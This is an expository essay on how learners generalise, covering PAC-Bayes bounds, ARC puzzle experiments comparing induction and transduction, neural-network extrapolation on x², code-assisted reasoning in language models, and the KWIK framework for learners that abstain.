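This reply relies on the same principle as the finite-class bound. The guarantees for the network and the 20-bit rule both hold because what was learned has a short description. Its only objection is to the claim that a learner must restrict itself to short rules in advance or produce one in readable form.

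PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a whole distribution of weight settings, Q, which they compare with a distribution P fixed before training. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee given above.) The bound loosens as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q grows. This divergence measures how far the data moved the learner from where it started. If many neighbouring settings fit the data about equally well, Q can spread over all of them and the divergence stays small. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that researchers have used such bounds to obtain informative guarantees for networks that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

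For neural networks, the best of these guarantees are still much weaker than estimates from testing on held-out data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) argues that even a guarantee tight enough to be informative often fails to explain why a network generalises. Compression is therefore only a partial explanation, and comparing the two ways of learning on a given kind of problem requires experiments.

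### The ARC puzzles

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Most puzzles have two to five example pairs of input and output grids. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver is given a new input and has to get every cell of its output right. In one puzzle, the input shows two maroon patterns separated by a blue bar, and the output marks in teal the positions that are maroon in neither pattern. Other puzzles involve symmetry, counting, or objects that fall as if under gravity.

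No two puzzles have the same rule, so a solver can't succeed by memorising rules. People find most of the puzzles manageable. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the organisation that now runs the benchmark.

Explicit rules had a clear lead at first. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, used a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. By 2024 results were mixed. Some researchers sampled thousands of Python programs from a language model and kept those that reproduced the examples. Others trained networks to output the grid directly and adjusted the weights again for each new puzzle. Each team also used its own model and training data, so researchers could not tell from the scores which of these differences mattered.

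### One network trained for two jobs

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest comparison so far in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They distinguished induction, which finds an explicit function that fits the examples and then applies it to the new input, from transduction, which predicts the new output directly. They trained two copies of the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a language model, one to do induction by writing a Python program for each puzzle and the other to do transduction by writing the output grid.

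Training needed far more puzzles than ARC contains. The team wrote Python solutions to 100 ARC training puzzles by hand, each with an English description and a second program that generated suitable input grids. GPT-4o-mini then combined and varied these "seeds" to produce 100,000 new puzzles. Both copies trained on the same new puzzles.

On a test puzzle, the induction model wrote thousands of candidate programs, and the system discarded any that failed to reproduce the example pairs. The transduction model's answers could not be checked this way because they came without a program to run on the examples. However, the transduction model always gave an answer, while the induction model sometimes found no program that fitted. The combined system therefore tried induction first and used transduction when every program failed.

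This comparison tested whether writing a rule and checking it before answering helps when training is held fixed. Both models learned by gradient descent, so the test did not compare a pure rule learner with a pure weight learner.

The overall scores were close, and which was higher depended on the training puzzles. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions for these puzzles, induction solved 11.1% of the 400 public validation puzzles and transduction solved 13.5%. When the larger GPT-4 wrote them, induction solved 18.8% and transduction 15.3%. In both cases, the two models mostly solved different puzzles.

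Two networks can solve different puzzles simply because training involves chance. To check whether chance explained the difference between induction and transduction, Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind from different random starting points. Models of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but induction and transduction models did not, so some puzzles suit one method better than the other.

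### What happened at larger scale

The team then enlarged the training set to 400,000 puzzles and improved how the transduction model answered by adding test-time training and reranking. Test-time training adjusts the model's weights for each puzzle before it predicts. Typically, the system treats each example pair in turn as the test, adds transformed copies such as rotations, and takes some gradient steps on this small set. Reranking presents the puzzle in several transformed versions and picks the most probable answer across them.

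| Solver | Validation puzzles solved, two tries each |
|---|---|
| Induction, 20,000 programs and a majority vote | 38% |
| Transduction | 29.1% |
| Transduction with test-time training | 39.25% |
| Transduction with test-time training and reranking | 43% |
| Both methods together | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

Test-time training, which adjusts the weights using only a few examples, raised transduction's score by about ten points, though the model had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of related puzzles.

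The 38% and 43% are less comparable than the earlier scores, because the larger set included 100,000 examples that only the transduction model used. The gain from combining the methods is more informative. Adding induction to the best transduction system solved a net 55 more of the 400 puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues scored 47.1% with their own system and 61.9% after adding both of Li and colleagues' models, slightly above the average person's score.

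About 9% of the sampled programs that reproduced every example still gave the wrong answer on the test grid. For roughly half of these false positives, most of the other programs that fit the same puzzle's examples were right, so a majority vote would have corrected the error. The 9% error rate is much lower than the finite-class bound would suggest, since Python can express very many wrong rules and each puzzle has only a few examples. One likely reason is that a wrong program rarely gets a whole grid right by luck, whereas the bound allows for rules that are only occasionally wrong. The model's training probably also steered it towards the kinds of rule that puzzle designers use.

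Induction needed a lot of computation to be this reliable. The full system needed too much to run on the contest's private test set, so the team entered a smaller one that sampled fewer than 400 programs per puzzle and did no test-time training. Induction solved 4% of the private puzzles and transduction 18%. On the public set, induction scored 14% and transduction 32.25% with the same smaller system. The private puzzles were harder for both methods, but induction lost a larger share of its score.

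### Which puzzles suited which method

Li and colleagues also used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each illustrate one concept. Induction did best on tasks such as counting, where a line of code gives an exact answer. Transduction did best on tasks that require judging how something looks, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. People make this judgement easily but would struggle to write a program that does so for every ragged shape. Induction also had an advantage on puzzles that combine several operations, because operations are easy to chain in code.

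Both models beat people on the 20% of validation puzzles that people found hardest, but did worse than people on the easiest 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that some rules are simple in Python but hard for people, and that people have prior knowledge that the synthetic puzzles didn't convey.

They found the split surprising because the two methods can, in theory, be equivalent. The straight line fitted earlier to (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) is an example. An inductive learner finds the best line, y = 4x − 10/3, and computes 36⅔ at x = 10. A transductive learner can skip the line and predict a weighted sum of the three observed outputs. For x = 10 the weights are −11/3, 1/3 and 13/3, so the sum is (−11 + 4 + 117)/3, also 36⅔. The two learners agree at every other x as well, provided the second recalculates its weights each time. The "kernel trick" extends this kind of equivalence to much more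 complex functions. Large enough networks can also approximate practically any function, so with unlimited training puzzles the two models should have converged on the same answers.

They had not converged after 400,000. The most likely explanation is that some functions are easier for a finite network with finite training to write as code, and others are easier for it to compute directly. If so, the difference depends on the particular networks and training sets, and may not persist in larger ones.

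### Making the two methods cooperate

A system that tries one method and then the other fails on any puzzle that needs both. In *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025) found that the method that works can differ between steps of the same problem. On one list-processing step, their inductive model wrote a correct operation for a running product, while the transductive model produced malformed output. On another, the transductive model predicted the right numbers, while the inductive model wrote code that divided by four instead of three.

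Their system, TIIPS, alternates between the two models. One predicts what the data should look like after the next step, and the other writes an operation to produce that data. TIIPS first tries to build the whole program without predictions. If that fails, it starts again with a prediction to guide the first step, then the first two steps, and so on. After the guided steps, the second model writes the remaining operations without predictions, aiming for the final output.

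Zenkner and colleagues compared TIIPS with a system that uses no predictions and with ExeDec, an earlier system that follows a prediction at every step. All three used the same program-writing network and were allowed to try the same number of programs. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved when the test differed systematically from training, such as by requiring longer programs.

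| Kind of task | No predictions | Predictions at every step (ExeDec) | Predictions for the first steps only (TIIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 6.3 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Processing lists | 12.0 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| Processing lists, with conditions | 16.8 | 23.3 | 29.8 |

The predictions were reliable for text, and following them throughout did no harm, but they were often wrong for lists, and ExeDec could not abandon a bad one. On the simpler list tasks, TIIPS solved about 221 problems per run that neither of the other systems solved, roughly 8% of all problems solved, so running the other two side by side would not have produced the same gain. However, absolute scores on lists were still low, and the networks were small. TIIPS also always ends with a program, so these results don't show how cooperation would work where no program can express the answer.

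### Where the ARC puzzles stand in late 2026

Li and colleagues' scores are now out of date. Models can solve nearly all of the original puzzles, since renamed ARC-AGI-1, and nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 whose puzzles usually combine two or more rules. In the results that ARC Prize had published by November 20, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second. The best models from Google and Anthropic matched it on the first and came within about two points on the second. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average person at about 53% on ARC-AGI-2. The leaderboard lists 100% for people because at least two people solved each puzzle.

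General-purpose language models therefore lead, but their scores don't show whether induction or transduction works better. Such a model can reason at length before it answers, and may state a rule, test it on the examples and revise it. It then outputs a grid, as a transductive model would. Li and colleagues thought that neither a better program search nor more data for direct prediction was likely to be fruitful, and that progress required combining induction and transduction more closely. Models that reason at length may do this, although nobody designed them to.

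The annual ARC Prize contest limits computing power, which makes the methods easier to tell apart. In 2025 the best entry, built by an NVIDIA team, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.20 each. NVIDIA explains that the team trained small models on synthetic puzzles and then on each test puzzle's examples, with no program search during the contest. Methods that write programs struggled under the same limits. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work by Trelis that ended with a score of 1.67%.

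Outside those limits, explicit rules did better, including rules that were not code. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system in which a language model proposes and improves instructions in plain English. It reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a record at the time. Berman's earlier version, which wrote Python, had scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. In 2023, GPT-4 had gained almost nothing from rules written in words without code. The newer system also used a newer language model, so the improvement may come more from that model's ability to follow instructions than from writing the rules in English.

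In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that four teams passed 85%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning together with test-time adaptation.

Combining the methods helped even when one of them was weak. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program that contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Together with NVIDIA's 2025 system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVIDIA's team had scored 24% alone, but on a different set of puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

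AlexNot also tests learning from few examples in the strict sense, because it has only the patterns that its designers wrote into it. A language model sees a puzzle's three or four examples after training on a large part of the internet, possibly including other ARC puzzles, and Li and colleagues' models had seen up to 400,000 synthetic ones. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network, which learns by adjusting weights, from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, without their test answers. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score. This result favours explicit rules when training data are scarce, but only modestly, because AlexNot's designers supplied by hand some of the concepts that Vakde's network had to learn. By December 2026, according to Faisal, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached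 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

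## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

The error bounds for finite classes give no guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training examples. A learner's behaviour on such inputs depends on how its rule extends beyond the training data.

### x² beyond the edge of the data

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on x² for values of x between −3 and 3, then examined their predictions outside that range. Each network had one layer of 64 units. A unit multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed activation function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a bend. The sum of many such graphs is a chain of straight pieces, with at most one bend per unit.

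Inside the training range, the chain can follow the curve closely. In a 12-unit network, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052 but raised the number of bends in use only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places.

With no data beyond x = 3 to produce another bend, the last piece continues indefinitely. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so that piece is roughly the line 6x − 9. It gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The gap is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², the square of the distance from the edge of the data.

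Networks with other activation functions fail in other ways. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the sigmoid network's predictions settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single unit of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, levels off on one side and approaches a sloping line on the other. The GELU network approached a sloping line on both sides, because 34 of its 64 units had positive input weights and sloped on the positive side, while the other 30 had negative weights and sloped on the negative side. The network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, but the correct value is 40,000 in both cases.

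Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, under the idealised assumptions of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps. In their experiments, the predictions of ordinary networks of various depths and widths straightened out almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

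### A rule the network can represent

The same kind of network extrapolates |x|, the absolute value of x, almost perfectly. Two ReLU units can represent it exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the training range includes the corner at zero, the outermost linear piece on each side is already correct and remains so when extended beyond the range. This is a control for the experiment on x², because it shows that these networks can extrapolate when they can represent the true rule.

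The data must also identify the rule. On inputs between 1 and 3, |x| and x are equal, so no learner could tell from those inputs alone whether the answer at −5 is 5 or −5. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network recovers a linear rule if it has enough training data and the inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input fixed or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors were much larger.

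Even meeting these two conditions does not ensure that a network extrapolates correctly. When Xu and colleagues trained networks to compute the sum of the absolute values of several inputs, the networks extrapolated correctly only with suitable training settings. The researchers also tested networks whose activation function squares its input. Those with two layers extrapolated a quadratic function well, but those with four did not, because the extra layers also introduced higher powers of the input.

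The weight learner that started from the formula ax² + bx + c was much more accurate far from the training data than the GELU network. Once each of its weights was within 0.01 of the correct value, its prediction at x = 200 could be off by at most about 400, or 1% of the true answer. The GELU network's prediction was 97% too low. Both learned by gradient descent, so the difference comes from the functions available to them.

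### Applying a rule to new people

Rocha and colleagues connect this failure to an older one, in which a model cannot apply a relation to people who were not in its training data. Their example is the logical rule that if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The variables can stand for anyone, so a program with this rule needs only the parent facts about a new family to identify its grandparents.

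Some models instead give each person a vector, or list of numbers, and adjust the vectors until simple arithmetic reproduces the known facts. With one number per person, Alice could be 0, her child Bob 1, and Bob's child Charlie 2. Going from parent to child then means adding 1, and going from grandparent to grandchild means adding 2. David, Eve and Frank belong to another family and have no numbers, so the model can't apply this arithmetic to them. It would work again if they were given numbers fitted to their own parent facts, say 10, 11 and 12. But every new person would need more fitting, which the logical rule doesn't require.

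This limit applies to models with a separately fitted vector for each person or object, and some networks avoid it. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) describes one, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). Its memory has two columns. When a picture arrives, one part of the network converts it into a vector and stores the vector in the "value" column. A separate controller, which learns the rule, writes its own label beside it in the "key" column. For each later picture, the memory returns the keys of the closest stored values, with a score for how well they match. The controller receives the keys and scores but not the pictures.

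Suppose ESBN has to recognise the pattern ABA, in which the third picture repeats the first. The second picture matches the first poorly, so the score is low. The third matches the first well, so the controller gets the first key back with a high score. These signals are much the same whichever two pictures appear, so a rule the controller learns from them can apply to new pictures.

Webb and colleagues tested four kinds of rule on pictures of 100 characters. In the hardest conditions, training covered only five characters, or two for the same-or-different task. ESBN still scored at least 95% on characters absent from training. Other networks, including a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), sometimes succeeded in easier conditions but failed in the hardest ones. Rocha and colleagues point out that ESBN's tasks only compare pictures within one problem. The grandparent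 rule, by contrast, links two facts through a person who appears in both.

### Matching the mechanism behind the data

Rocha and colleagues propose a single criterion for both kinds of failure, exactness at inference. Under this criterion, a system generalises beyond its training data only if its computation for a new input has the same structure as the mechanism that produced the data. The parts and operations of the two must correspond for every permitted input, not only where there were examples. If the mechanism is x², a program that squares its input meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a series of straight segments fitted to the curve does not, however small its error between −3 and 3.

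A calculation can be exact without using discrete values. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, and the grass gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. The chance of wet grass is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, which follows exactly from the three given probabilities even though probability is a continuous scale. A network's answers depend on a fitted approximation even if it outputs only "wet" or "dry".

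The criterion also doesn't specify a training method. ∂ILP, which meets it, uses gradient descent to search for a logical rule, then extracts the rule and discards the network. Its developers trained it on integers from 0 to 6 and reported that the learned program worked on integers of any size. Logic Tensor Networks also use logical formulas in training, but when the system answers a question, it still uses fitted networks to determine whether each basic statement is true. Rocha and colleagues therefore count Logic Tensor Networks as failing the criterion.

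The criterion is supported by argument rather than proof. Rocha and colleagues name three results that would refute their position. The first is a fitted approximation that exactly matches a mechanism outside the class it can represent, even on inputs chosen to expose errors. The second is a network design whose exactness carries over to new domains without a person specifying the structure for each one. The third is a network that keeps getting better at extrapolating a mechanism outside its representable class as its data or size grows, without levelling off.

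*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes small controllers trained by gradient descent to do arithmetic on a grid, much as a person does column addition on squared paper. At each step, the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. The training traces recorded what an expert program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state, such as whether it was carrying a one. After training on 250 traces of additions with at most three digits, a controller could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Another controller, trained on 5-digit multiplication, could multiply 1,000-digit numbers.

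On balance, these controllers support the criterion. Papazov and colleagues extracted discrete controllers from the trained ones and proved that the discrete controllers follow the intended algorithms exactly on numbers of any length. The proofs for the trained controllers depend on assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers supported with measurements. The experiment shows that small weight adjustments can find an exact rule if the learner has a suitable form and informative enough data, both of which the researchers supplied.

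### A false rule, a missing rule and a constant answer

The criterion describes a successful learner but not how to build one. In the examples so far, people chose the squaring function, the two-column memory and the grid. Rocha and colleagues regard this as the main unsolved problem. Learners that test explicit rules also depend on human choices, but a list of permitted operations is easier to inspect and change than a preference spread across a network's design.

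Some evidence suggests that people do not always have to build in the structure. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes parts of ordinary language models that operate on abstract variables rather than particular words, although nobody designed them to. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on an abstract task developed some of the same parts. Neither paper shows that the models apply their variables exactly, which the criterion requires.

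An explicit rule can also fit the data and still be false. Suppose a learner has the values of x² at the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3. The formula

x² + x(x² − 1)(x² − 4)(x² − 9)

fits all seven exactly, because the added part is zero at each of them. At x = 6 it gives 181,476, which makes the ReLU line's answer of 27 look very good. A preference for short formulas would select x², but the seven points alone do not. The ARC programs that reproduced every example and then failed on the test grid were real cases of the same problem.

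Rocha and colleagues reply that a wrong rule is wrong in the same way everywhere, so a person can inspect it and find the mistake, while a fitted approximation gets gradually worse without any sign of trouble. They also argue that an exact rule can show which questions about distant inputs can already be answered from the data. But finding the mistake requires either someone who knows what the rule should look like or new data that contradict it. The criterion can't replace either, because you have to know the mechanism to check whether a rule matches it.

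As inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of many networks tend to move towards a constant rather than continue along a straight line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed this in networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They used eight datasets and changed the test inputs progressively, for example by adding noise to photographs or replacing them with sketches. The constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data. For x² on evenly spread values between −3 and 3, with squared error as the loss, it would be the average, 3.

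Kang and colleagues traced this to the signals inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that line up less well with the weights, so the signals shrink from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

Rocha and colleagues accept these results and limit their claim about runaway errors to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation, the step in many networks that keeps internal signals within a fixed range. They still count the constant as a failure, and perhaps a more dangerous one, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. Kang and colleagues found a use for the constant. They trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With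 ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain, and the networks tended towards abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Abstaining this way does not meet the exactness criterion, but a user may well prefer it to a confident error.

### Which outputs inherit a network's limits

Most modern systems combine fitted networks with other parts, and many of them still extrapolate in some respects. Rocha and colleagues' rule for such hybrids is that an output inherits the limits of every fitted part on its inference path, the chain of calculations that leads to it, but not those of fitted parts elsewhere in the system. ESBN can apply rules to new pictures because its design keeps the picture vectors out of the controller's path.

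Networks that learn 1/r², where r is the distance from a central point, illustrate the rule. One design computes r exactly from the coordinates and fits only the dependence on r. Its error at angles absent from training was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar inputs. At unfamiliar distances, where the fitted part has to extrapolate, its error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of an ordinary network. An engineer could have predicted from the design alone that new distances would cause trouble and new angles would not, but not that this network would do worse than the ordinary one.

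When a system chains fitted parts together, their errors can build up. If each of 20 steps adds an error of at most 0.0001 and later steps pass errors on unchanged, the total is at most 0.002. If each step doubles the error it receives before adding its own, the total can reach about 105. A chain of exact steps adds no error, however long it is.

A network can also help choose a rule without doing the calculation itself. For example, a language model may write the wrong program, but an interpreter executes the program. If the rule for hybrids is right, language models should therefore perform much better on long, exact calculations when they can run code.

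### Longer problems, with and without code

Some of the early evidence on language models was hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length failed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and had trouble following an algorithm even when the prompt supplied it. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, and *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that models often cut answers short because they are so long. If so, some of the apparent collapse came from incomplete answers rather than an inability to solve the puzzle.

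*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a task whose answer is always short. A hidden formula consists of many terms, each with an on–off switch and three variables chosen from 12. A term is true when its switch is on and its three variables are all 1, and the label is 1 when an odd number of terms are true. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 labelled rows of data, and has to name the three variables in the next term. To do this, it must work out and cancel the known terms' effect on each label, then find which three variables explain what remains.

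As the list of known terms grows, the amount of data stays the same, but the model has more to keep track of. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in any row, the model has roughly 2,000 terms to check. Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The table shows the number of correct answers out of completed attempts. A guess would have a 1 in 220 chance of being correct.

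| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

A further test by Koplow and colleagues showed that running the code mattered more than having it. Two smaller models first solved a step by writing and running a program. The researchers then left the program and its output in the prompt, turned off execution, and asked for the next term. Both models scored at about the level of guessing, even with three chances to revise. GPT-4 had shown a similar weakness in 2023, when it could write good rules but applied them badly.

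Smaller models failed at shallower depths than Sol and Opus, so the stronger models released since may succeed at greater depths without code. The task also measures something narrower than originality. Koplow and colleagues themselves write that reported solutions to open problems, such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, suggest that reasoning models have some ability to go beyond their training data.

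In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a similar gap on puzzles that require putting items in order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, twelve models solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% with a search program. The difference overstates what a model would gain from writing its own code, because the search program was ready-made and exact. The program did most of the task, and the remaining failures came from the part the model still did, such as copying the puzzle into the program in the wrong format.

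Guo and colleagues attribute the unaided failures to the way transformers retrieve earlier information, which becomes less reliable as the reasoning gets longer. As evidence, they report that extra training on ideal solutions improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. They tried this on only one model, with eight billion weights, so it is weak evidence of a limit on transformers in general.

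Transformers can extrapolate without code on some problems. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer learned to follow chains of links one step at a time and then solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any in training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking word positions, a transformer that writes out its reasoning can learn methods that carry over to longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰, a class that very shallow circuits can solve. This limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. As with |x| and x², success depends on whether the learner can represent a rule that keeps working outside the training range.

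In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained the same language model on short tasks with and without harnesses (programs that control what the model reads and does), then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model without a harness often scored higher in training but improved less on the long versions. A harness that let the model run code did well where one program could handle any length, such as tracing links through a network. It struggled when each step called for judgement, such as labelling every question in a long list by type, because no simple program can do that.

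The best results on those tasks came from a harness in which the model writes code that cuts the text into short pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, so each copy works on an input of familiar size. The method also carried over to some new subjects, such as from types of question to spam. But a fitted network still processes each piece, so by the rule for hybrids the method should fail if the pieces are too unlike the model's training data.

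## When can a learner know that it should not answer?

A learner can avoid a wrong answer on an unfamiliar input by declining to answer. To do this well, it has to tell which questions its data settle and which they leave open. The learner that still held both x² and 3x − 2 after two points could do this by checking whether both formulas gave the same value for the new input.

A learner can abstain by answering only if every rule in its version space gives the same answer, and otherwise outputting "I don't know". If the true rule is in the version space, a unanimous answer must be correct, because the true rule gives that answer too.

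### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turns this idea into a formal requirement called KWIK. The learner is given a hypothesis class H. An adversary picks the true rule from H and then picks inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know", and it sees the true output only after saying "I don't know". Every prediction must be within a small distance ε of the truth. A single prediction outside that distance fails the run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. There must also be a limit on how many times the learner abstains, or it could pass by never answering.

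The adversary may choose any inputs, so KWIK, unlike the error bounds for finite classes, does not assume that new inputs resemble old ones.

If H is finite and the data contain no errors, a simple algorithm called enumeration meets the requirement. It starts with every rule in H. For each input, if all the remaining rules predict the same output, it returns that output. If they disagree, it returns "I don't know", receives the true output and deletes every rule that predicted something else.

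Enumeration abstains at most |H| − 1 times. The algorithm abstains only when two remaining rules give different outputs. They can't both be right, so the algorithm deletes at least one rule after each abstention. It never deletes the true rule, so it can delete at most |H| − 1 of the |H| rules it starts with.

Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight on every visit unless another regular, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner wants to predict whether a group will fight, but doesn't know who these two people are.

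With five regulars, the instigator could be any of five people and the peacemaker any of the other four. That makes 20 possible rules, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 19 times. An owner who memorised what happened with each group might have to see all 2⁵ = 32 groups. With 30 regulars, the limits are 869 for enumeration and more than a billion for memorising.

Suppose the five are Ann, Bob, Cal, Dee and Eve, and on the first night Ann, Bob and Cal come in. Six of the 20 rules predict a fight and 14 do not, so the owner can't say whether there will be one. A fight breaks out, which leaves only those six rules. The instigator must be Ann, Bob or Cal, and the peacemaker must be Dee or Eve. The owner can now predict that there will be no fight if only Dee and Eve come in, although that has never happened. The owner still can't predict what will happen if only Ann and Dee come in,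 because they would fight only if Ann is the instigator and Eve the peacemaker.

### Rivals can be continuous

The rules about the bar are discrete, but the method also works with rules that are not. In another example from Li, Littman and Walsh, a driver repeatedly makes the same trip by a top, middle or bottom route. Each stretch of road has a known list of three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are the same for every stretch, but the driver doesn't know them. They are [1, 2, 0], so a stretch with the numbers [1, 1, 1] has a cost of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

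Each route has four stretches labelled [1, 1, 1], which cost 12 in total, and the routes differ in their other stretches. The driver takes the middle route first because it has the fewest stretches, and sees what each of its stretches costs.

| Route | Other stretches | True cost | Estimate with fitted weights [1, 1, 1] | What the first trip settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | open |
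| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

(Li, Littman and Walsh give the cost of the bottom route as 15 in one place and 14 in another. The stretches add up to 14.)

A learner that fits one set of weights might choose [1, 1, 1], which matches the costs of the first trip exactly. Those weights predict that the middle route has the lowest cost, although it is actually the second best. The learner keeps taking it for ever, because it sees the same costs on every trip and so has no reason to change its weights.

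The other kind of learner works out which costs the first trip has determined. Every set of weights that fits the trip has the form [1, 2 − s, s], where s can be any number. The bottom route costs 12 + (2 − s) + s = 14 for every s, so the learner knows its cost without having driven it. The top route costs 12 + 2s, which could be any number. The learner provisionally assumes that the unknown stretches are free, so it tries the top route on the second trip and finds that they are. This shows that s = 0, so the learner now knows all three weights and takes the best route from then on. In general, with d weights, this method takes a wrong route at most d times.

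Both learners use continuous weights, so the advantage comes from keeping track of all the weights that fit, not from discreteness. The learner only has to check whether it can build a new stretch's label by adding and subtracting multiples of the labels it has seen, as in [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. It doesn't need to list infinitely many candidates.

The same method works for the formula ax² + bx + c, which is a weighted sum of x², x and 1. A KWIK learner with this formula would output "I don't know" at x = 1, 2 and 3, and could then give the correct answer for any x, including 100 for x = 10. Gradient descent on the same three points gave an answer for x = 10 at every step, even when its weights were still far off.

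A learner can treat whole families of continuous rules as competing hypotheses. Suppose the true rule is either a straight line or the distance |x − c| from an unknown point c, and the first two observations are (2, 2) and (8, 4). Only the distance rule with c = 4 and the line x/3 + 4/3 fit both observations. At x = 1 the distance rule predicts 3 and the line predicts 5/3, so the learner abstains. When it then learns that the true value is 3, it discards the whole family of lines.

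### The price of never being wrong

The guarantee holds only if the class contains the true rule. If the true rule is x² but the class contains only straight lines, the points (1, 1) and (2, 4) leave 3x − 2 as the only candidate. The learner then confidently answers 28 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100. Under KWIK, it would not discover the error, because it sees the true output only after abstaining. Li, Littman and Walsh left open how to adapt the framework to classes that don't contain the true rule.

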